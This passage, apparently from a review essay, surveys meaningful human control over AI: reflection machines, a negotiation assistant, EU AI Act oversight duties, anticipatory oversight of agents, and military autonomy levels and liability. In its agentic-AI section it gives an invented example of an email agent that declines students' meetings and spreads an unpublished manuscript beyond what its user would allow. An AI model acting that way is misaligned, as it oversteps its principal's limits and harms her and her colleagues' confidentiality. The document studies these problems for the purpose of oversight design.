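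Evidence for reflection machines is still limited. An early prototype handled four multiple-choice cases, two medical and two legal, and asked one question after each answer. It showed that such a system could be built with little specialist knowledge, but not that it improved decisions. The back-pain version was still hypothetical in 2023. Haselager and colleagues planned to test whether it reduced overreliance, whether decisions became more accurate without taking too long, and how doctors experienced it. They also warned that a reflection machine adds its own designers to the chain of responsibility, and could create a new responsibility gap if it were as opaque as the system it questions.

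Research on similar designs is moderately encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that questions from the AI, written explanations and displays of the AI's confidence were among the features that best reduced overreliance on wrong advice. Charts and other visual explanations were less reliable. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites other studies in which an added reflection step improved decisions, but cautions that fluent text from a language model can make a wrong answer seem credible. A reflection machine that writes persuasively could therefore weaken users' judgement, which it is meant to strengthen.

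### Reflecting together

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2024, chapter 11) proposes that the person and the software reflect together on a moral value such as fairness, and that every adaptation be a joint activity. This is meant to resolve a tension between the two conditions of meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Software has to adapt to changing circumstances to track people's reasons, but if it adapts by itself, the people around it may stop understanding what it does, and tracing fails.

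The structure comes from a standard engineering model for systems that manage themselves. The model is a loop of four steps, monitor, analyse, plan and execute, which share a knowledge base. Engineers designed it to relieve people of routine management, and Jonker and colleagues put people back in wherever a step has moral implications:

- **Monitor.** The software collects data and reports measures related to the value, such as a fairness score. The person adds what the software cannot observe. Either can raise an alarm.
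- **Analyse.** Each explains the problem to the other, and they check that the explanations have worked.
- **Plan.** They discuss what to change, who will change it and how to monitor the result. The person makes the final decision, and the system logs the reasoning so that someone can trace it later.
- **Execute.** They carry out the plan and keep watching, since the change may itself need changing.

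The knowledge base draws on wide reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy associated with John Rawls. The method brings together judgements about particular cases, general moral principles, and background theories about people and society. When a principle conflicts with a firm judgement, a person keeps revising one or the other until all three elements fit together. In software, a principle might become a rule or a measure, and the judgements might become a set of past decisions that people found acceptable. The background theories might describe the limits of how people and machines process information. Jonker and colleagues intend the method to make people's justifications open to one another, and do not expect it to work like an algorithm.

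### The negotiation assistant

The Reflective Pocket Negotiator is a hypothetical example that extends an existing program, which estimates what each side in a negotiation wants and suggests bids. The user wants to negotiate fairly, and the assistant offers three principles. Under equity, each side gains in proportion to what it contributed; under equality, both gain about the same; and under need, the needier side gains more.

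To show what equality would mean, the assistant marks the egalitarian point, which is the efficient outcome with the highest minimum utility. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Utility measures how good an outcome is for one side, on a scale from 0 for its worst result to 1 for its best. In symbols:

EP = argmax<sub>a ∈ F</sub> min<sub>p ∈ P</sub> u<sub>p</sub>(a)

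Here F is the set of efficient outcomes, P is the set of parties and u<sub>p</sub>(a) is party p's utility from outcome a. (The chapter prints "argmin", but its wording makes clear that "min" is meant.) The three offers below are invented for illustration and are assumed to be the only ones possible.

| Offer | User's utility | Other side's utility | Lower of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
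| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |

All three are efficient, because moving from any one to another makes someone worse off. B is the egalitarian point because its worse-off side gets 0.60. C has the highest total but leaves the user with only 0.45.

Utility scores do not measure how much each side needs the deal. A utility of 0.60 could mean a pleasant extra to a rich seller and a month's rent to a poor buyer. The assistant also cannot infer need from the worst deal each side would accept, because a desperate person may accept almost anything. It therefore draws a second line through the possible outcomes, marking those where the benefits are in balance with each side's needs. Jonker and colleagues define the line of equal utility mathematically but give no formula for the line of balanced needs, so someone still has to decide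 how much more the needier side should get.

In the story, the user is better off than the other party and chooses the need principle. The other party rejects a bid that clearly favours them. The assistant reports that the other party seems to be aiming for equality, and the user talks to them and realises that the generous offer has hurt their pride. The user adds a side job that the other party can do in return, which makes the balanced deal equal as well.

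The story suggests a sensible division of labour in which the software detects a pattern in the bids and a person finds out what it means. However, the chapter reports no user study, so it is unknown whether real negotiators would choose a principle thoughtfully or click on the first one. The user in the example also escapes the conflict between need and equality by enlarging the deal, which is not always possible.

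### From human control to human oversight

Chapter 7, by Juliane Beck and Thomas Burri, compares "human control" in international law with "human oversight" in the draft EU AI Act. According to Abbink and colleagues, the chapter focuses on people's role as a fail-safe when they use recommender and decision-support systems. Kowalczewska, who separately compares the Act with the debate on autonomous weapons, also treats the need for human oversight as common ground, although the Act excludes military uses.

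The two terms differ in what they ask for. Campaigners for meaningful human control over weapons wanted a person to start each attack. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, and Article 14 mainly regulates how providers design high-risk systems, so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

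- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Most systems don't require a person to approve each output. But for remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

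These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, as the National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. A surgeon who is aware of tunnel vision can still miss a stenosis. *The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Act gives little detail on how to carry out oversight, which is understandable because AI's uses vary so widely. A 2025 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, is more critical and warns that human involvement under EU technology law may be only a formality.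 Herbert's case supports the warning, because he could have overridden the hiring software at any time but nothing he saw gave him a reason to.

### Care and surgery

The handbook's three chapters on medicine and care are about what control should protect besides safety. According to Abbink and colleagues, Anco Peeters argues in chapter 4 that meaningful human control can enable and promote the virtues of people who provide care. On this view, a perfectly safe care robot could still be bad if, for instance, it left a nurse with no occasion to practise patience or compassion. Control can also go too far, which Ezio Di Nucci discusses in chapter 14.

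Chapter 8, by Susanne Beck, Simon Gerndt, David Samhammer and Peter Dabrock, is about who has authority when a doctor, a patient and a decision-support system all contribute to a medical decision. Abbink and colleagues say it uses empirical research to show how meaningful human control can reconcile such systems with the sovereignty of both doctor and patient, but they don't describe the research. Including the patient changes the problem, because a doctor who questions the software carefully may protect her own authority and still leave the patient out of the decision.

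In chapter 12, Fanny Ficuciello, Mohammad Hossein Hamedani and Guglielmo Tamburrini discuss surgical robots. According to Abbink and colleagues, the chapter examines how different levels of autonomy affect the interaction between surgeon and robot, where autonomy conflicts with meaningful human control, and which technical features help or hinder accountability. At a low level of autonomy, a robot might only reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. At a higher level, it might stitch a wound by itself while the surgeon watches. The surgeon, like the driver of an automated car, must then be ready to take over at short notice from a machine that usually works without help.

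Judging whether control is adequate in such settings depends partly on measuring it. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) proposed three measurable components, which they call subjective, normative and moral control, and tried them out in an experiment where people and AI performed triage during a pandemic outbreak.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

All these proposals assume that a system can respond to the right human reasons if people can identify them. Kozlovski objects that reasons often fail to settle what to do, even when everyone has all the facts, and calls this "reasons underdetermination". The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the matter, and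 it usually doesn't.

It is a problem for tracking because a system has to act. Kozlovski considers three ways of specifying which reasons the system should follow. Designers could restrict it to good reasons, but good reasons often conflict. They could set moral boundaries on its operation, but hard choices would remain within them. Or they could use the scale of proximal and distal reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested a simple rule for this, that a system should follow a proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. Kozlovski replies that giving each reason a numerical value would invent a unit that may not exist, and that it would be absurd, for example, to calculate the perfect punishment for soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages.

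This last criticism is partly unfair, because a position on the scale is not a weight. The rule can also settle some conflicts without numbers, such as the one between a driver's wish to speed and road safety. But it cannot settle conflicts between equally distant reasons, such as a hospital's commitments to treat the sickest patients first and to save as many lives as possible.

Tracing also becomes harder. If software recommends giving an organ to one patient and not another, the doctor has to be able to say why. "She is younger" is a reason, but it does not explain why youth outweighed everything in the other patient's favour. A doctor who sees that either choice would be reasonable may also feel she has no grounds to challenge the recommendation, and so defer to it.

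Kozlovski suggests that systems could detect such cases and pass them to a person. Another approach is to define the goal more precisely. A third comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it.

Joint reflection of the kind Jonker and colleagues propose answers part of the objection. Their assistant asks the user to choose a principle of fairness, rather than calculating which one is correct, and then helps to apply it. This choice, which Herbert never had, is close to Chang's idea of commitment. The system can track it, and a log makes the decision traceable to the person who made it.

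But the choice remains just as open after joint reflection. Two careful people could each reach an equilibrium and still disagree, and the patient who did not get the organ may reasonably ask why the doctor's commitment should count. No one could add a side job to that decision to satisfy both sides. The software would also have to recognise an underdetermined case before it could ask for help, and a system that scores one patient 0.71 and another 0.70 may just recommend the first. Reflection machines work best where there is a fact to find, like the stenosis. In an open case, more questions might only add good reasons on both sides.

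### Agents that act all day

Unlike decision support, AI agents that plan and carry out many steps by themselves often don't give a person a moment to decide. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that an agent can follow its user's immediate reasons at every step and still fail to follow the more distant ones.

In one example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. In one week it declines several meetings for sensible reasons, such as a slot that is already full. But most of the declined requests come from students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and she cares a great deal about mentoring. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several colleagues. Each has a plausible reason to see it, but together the messages spread confidential work more widely than she would have allowed. Approving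 each message herself would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and a review at the end of the week would come too late for the students.

Baum and colleagues therefore want her to set out her distal reasons in advance, in what they call a normative agenda. The agenda states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and duties it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She later reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. If the agenda had told the agent to alert her after declining two students in a week, she would have caught the problem early.

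But she would have had to think of that instruction, and people often discover what they care about only when something goes wrong. Baum and colleagues accept this, so they make revision part of the method. The agenda also does not solve Kozlovski's problem, since it cannot determine exactly how many student meetings outweigh an interview with a journalist. Their example is invented, and they do not test whether busy people would keep such an agenda up to date.

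They also hold that the user must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. This standard is stricter than the one Kozlovski applies to Herbert. It is fairer to the researcher than it would be to Herbert, because she chose the agent and wrote its instructions, while his company chose the software he used.

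## Military systems: prior command, criminal law and team design

Instructions set in advance carry more risk when the agent is armed. A researcher can apologise for the meetings her AI agent declined, but nobody can undo an attack on the wrong building. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) assign three roles to the people who control a weapon:

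- As "fail-safe actors", they help prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians.
- As "accountability attractors", they preserve the conditions under which a court can hold someone criminally responsible.
- As "moral agency enactors", they ensure that people, not machines, take the decisions that affect anyone's life, body or property, including those of enemy soldiers.

A weapon can satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. Image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a soldier would be unlikely to make. So a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may still need a person to catch the strange ones. A weapon that never made mistakes would not need this fail-safe, but the moral objection would remain, because nobody would have decided that its targets should die.

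Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of control for all weapons. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can abort |
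| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the goals beforehand and has no further part |

They would require level 1 or 2 by default, and allow less control only where states had agreed on an exception for a particular weapon and use. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only shoots down incoming shells and missiles. They rule out level 5 unless the area and time are so limited that a person is still clearly choosing the target.

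### Command given in advance

In chapter 5 of the handbook, *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) defends a form of control that falls mostly at level 5. The chapter starts from the problem that people and machines work at different speeds. Nobody can follow every member of a large swarm at once. A cyber defence may act before anyone can react, and an undersea surveillance vessel may do so little for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention. In each case, the person formally in charge may be unable to exercise responsibility while the system is operating.

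Devitt's model for a solution is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Such directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted to refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. The military version is an "advance control directive", which a commander would prepare in several steps:

1. The commander works with lawyers, technical specialists and people with operational experience to build a digital model of the mission.
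2. They rehearse it at a speed people can follow. They slow down a cyber defence to examine each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol so that its few events come close together. They test a swarm at full speed and then study the range of results.
3. The commander decides which actions to authorise and what should trigger them.
4. The signed directive describes the machine and its weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the legal obligations and the commander's attitude to risk. It also divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander.
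5. During the mission, the machine compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the limits. It keeps a record for the commander to review when contact resumes.

This could satisfy the tracing condition well, since the commander would have studied the system closely and accepted responsibility for it in writing. But Devitt holds that moral responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act, so a commander who signed based on selective information would not be fully responsible.

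The medical analogy is weaker on who bears the consequences. A patient consents to what happens to their own body, while a commander authorises force against people who have not consented. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders risk less than patients do. She replies that commanders still face legal responsibility and possible moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but not the authority a patient has over the outcome.

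Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. Devitt suggests that machines may be easier to plan for, since designers can restrict what they do and a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. But a care directive usually guides a relative or doctor, who can see when the patient's situation no longer matches the document, whereas a weapon that is out of contact has nobody beside it to make that judgement.

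### Limits set in advance and the need to intervene

Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross demands effective human supervision of autonomous weapon systems, with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on those that target people. A directive can meet the demand for supervision while the commander still has a working link to the machine, but not on the missions for which Devitt mainly designed it, where no one can intervene for a time.

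Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, argues that people can control a weapon without being able to intervene, as long as they set the rules it follows. Wood borrows a term for this, being in the "policy loop" rather than the "firing loop". For example, an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations might be able to tell tanks from cars but sometimes confuse them with bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out, and the weapon then extends the commander's will.

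Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, to which people surrender their judgement. The main example is a decision-support system that recommends targets. An analyst who approves its recommendations out of habit is at level 3 on the scale above, yet may be deciding less than a commander who planned a level 5 attack carefully. The comparison is useful, but it sets a careful commander against a careless analyst, and a commander could also sign a directive out of habit.

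Wood also rejects part of the tracking condition. A thermostat is under its owner's control even though it cannot respond to the owner's moral reasons, such as a sick visiting colleague's need for a warm room. Similarly, if the anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer after the commander knowingly took that risk, Wood considers the weapon to have been under meaningful human control. This view preserves accountability but does less to prevent harm, because nobody can call the weapon off once a farmer comes out at night.

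Armed forces have sometimes wanted that later chance to decide. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile that could only choose its targets autonomously. This conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) propose a more precise test in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*. They accept control in advance only if the person has "anticipatory awareness", an accurate picture of the morally important situations the machine will meet. In their example, an operator plans a drone's route over a village to avoid sacred buildings. If the drone then meets a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions, the operator may have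 lost meaningful control even though no one has broken a rule.

They apply the test to the Israeli Harpy, which searches for a specified radar signal for up to two hours and attacks the source. The operator therefore has to predict only two hours ahead, and the weapon is not meant for cities. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a newer version can search for nine hours, during which an enemy could move a radar next to a school or hospital. On this test, Devitt's directives suit a short mission in the open sea much better than a long one in a town, however thorough the rehearsal.

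### Responsibility for failing to stop an attack

When a weapon has a supervisor, the law must settle what happens if that person fails to act. According to Abbink and colleagues, Marta Bo's chapter 9 discusses states' obligations to ensure meaningful human control under international criminal law. Bo's earlier *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) argued that states should adopt a treaty duty to ensure such control, and that criminal law could help define it.

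The argument begins with the most likely case, in which someone recklessly or negligently fails to stop an autonomous weapon from massacring civilians. Few soldiers will use one to do so deliberately. Treaties define the relevant war crimes as actions, such as launching an attack on civilians, so prosecutors need a way to treat a failure to act as equivalent to an action.

Most national legal systems equate failing to prevent harm with causing it if the person had a legal duty to act and could have done so. The laws of war already contain such a duty. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. National laws and military manuals usually impose this duty on individuals.

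Bo concludes that a treaty should require states to ensure meaningful human control and to turn that obligation into specific duties for identifiable people. The treaty should also ensure that those people have the knowledge and practical means to carry out their duties. Prosecutors could then charge an operator who neglected a clear duty to stop an attack, without proving that the operator intended or foresaw exactly what the machine would do.

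The main difficulty is that the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, has no general rule on crimes by omission. Bo cites the legal commentator Dörmann, who holds that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only if the failure shows an intent to attack protected people or objects. On this view, the court could not convict an operator who was merely careless, and Bo accepts that a responsibility gap would remain. The proposed treaty would only partly close this gap unless states also changed the criminal law.

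It is fair to hold operators liable for failing to stop a weapon only if they were able to stop it, but an army could then protect its operators from prosecution by buying weapons that nobody can stop. This is a good reason to place a duty on states as well. Under an advance control directive, the individual duty would have to fall mainly on the planners, whom existing rules on precautions already cover.

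### Dividing the work between soldiers and machines

Giving an operator the practical means to act is an engineering problem. Chapter 13, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), bases its approach on three principles. The first is that meaningful human control should guide every phase of analysis, design and evaluation. The second is that this control depends on the people, the machines, their interaction and the setting together. The third is that it extends over time, since several people may exercise it, some before a mission and some during it.

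Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision broadly, as one that affects human values such as safety or privacy. In their view, people should make all such decisions, though machines may carry them out. A guided torpedo fits this rule because someone chose its target before launch. An unmanned vessel instructed to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat is a harder case. They concede that no clear boundary exists and that experts must judge how much room the machine has to interpret its orders.

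To divide tasks in practice, they propose "team design patterns", reusable arrangements of who does what and when. In one of these, a drone does the routine work of surveying an area at low altitude by itself while a person monitors it. When civilians appear on the drone's camera, the person takes over and makes the moral decision of whether a thorough inspection matters more than the civilians' privacy, then either keeps the drone low or sends it higher.

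Like a partly automated car, this pattern works only if the person is available and understands the situation in time. In another pattern, the person sets a rule before the mission, such as forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone follows it. Nobody has to take over suddenly, but the drone must recognise civilians without help. A third pattern combines rules set in advance with a person who can still make the final decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues generally favour this combination, which comes closest to filling all three roles.

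They illustrate their method with a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence on an unarmed, dog-shaped robot of a kind they expected to exist in about eight years. In the scenario, an explosion destroys part of a block of flats in a fictional country, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or terrorism. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

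Eight soldiers walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. Some said they felt less in control when they could not see a robot, and could not always be sure that a robot they did see was not hostile. The designers so added requirements to display each robot's location and activity. At a workshop a week later, the soldiers discussed which values mattered most. They wanted robots to assist and people to remain responsible, particularly when deciding which victims to treat first. They also raised practical problems, such as a camera at a height of 70 centimetres, which could miss things a standing person would see.

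Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for evaluating such teams. The first is whether people feel in control, which questionnaires and interviews can record. The second, moral ability, covers whether they had the expertise, time and situational awareness to decide well. For the third, which concerns values, evaluators ask team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

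Moral ability is the most informative of these, since people can feel in control of a machine they misunderstand. The values measure relies on the soldiers' own judgement, and the residents of the flats might judge a house search differently. The case study was an early exploration. It shows that the method can produce useful requirements, but because it did not compare design patterns, it does not show that the resulting teams would be under better control.

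### Too much control

Several of the eight soldiers said control was important but should not increase their workload by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. Their concern is a practical version of Ezio Di Nucci's question in chapter 14 about whether there can be too much control. A soldier who must approve every movement has less attention for the decision to enter a house, so adding approvals could reduce meaningful control.

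Abbink and his fellow editors agree that human control "should not be overrated", since less of it can sometimes be safer. They add that anyone who judges technology by its consequences might see a duty to replace human operators where machines protect people better.

Ship defence is probably the clearest military example. The Goalkeeper gun can fire autonomously at fast incoming missiles over open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Waiting for a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed. Van Diggelen and colleagues also ask whether it is moral to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot did not meet the standard of control in all possible conditions. They would restrict autonomy by place and use, allowing an armed land robot on an open battlefield, for example, but not in a city.

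None of this shows that less control is better in general. Goalkeeper can safely operate on its own because its task is narrow and it fires at missiles, not people. Giving the same independence to a weapon that targets individuals would remove the fail-safe where mistakes are most likely, and would raise the moral objection that doesn't apply to shooting down missiles.

### What twelve experts had in mind

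Designers can apply these distinctions only if they understand one another's terms. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed 12 experts from Australia and the Netherlands for *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025). Each had more than ten years' experience; four worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

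The interviewers presented eight real or imagined systems, including an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a small drone that kills people it identifies by their faces, and an AI agent that spreads propaganda. They showed the experts three systems at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control and how they differed from the third. An expert might answer that two of them allow continuous control and one does not. The experts then rated all eight systems from 1 to 5 on each distinction they had made.

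The experts produced 156 distinctions. The researchers sorted 111 of them into 17 shared categories. Autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control came up most often, but no category was used by all the experts. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, the average overlap between two experts was about 0.18. Ratings differed most on whether a system was part of a team, followed by trust, moral sensitivity and training. The experts also disagreed widely about which systems were morally permissible, though on average they judged the propaganda agent the worst.

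The study supports the view that specialists talk past one another, but it probably overstates how much they disagree about control itself. The method encourages people to find new distinctions, and two experts can mention different features without contradicting each other. Only three answers concerned team membership, so the large disagreement on that topic means little. The researchers also had to decide which differently worded answers meant the same thing. None of the 12 experts was recruited as a lawyer, although much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about law.

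### Current diplomacy

According to Wood, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood suggests that some states found the older phrase too political. The group's 2025 draft would require a responsible chain of command and weapons whose effects are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use. These conditions resemble the tracing condition. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty, but van Diggelen and colleagues noted in 2025 that states had not yet agreed on a binding principle.

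National policies use similar language. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that a 2023 US defence directive requires weapons to be designed so that users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that British policy refers to the appropriate form of human involvement for each use. According to Wood, the US directive also requires that trained operators be able to understand an autonomous weapon readily, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

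The word "appropriate" leaves open how much control is enough. One state could count a soldier's approval of each target as appropriate control, while another could count a directive that a commander signed days earlier.
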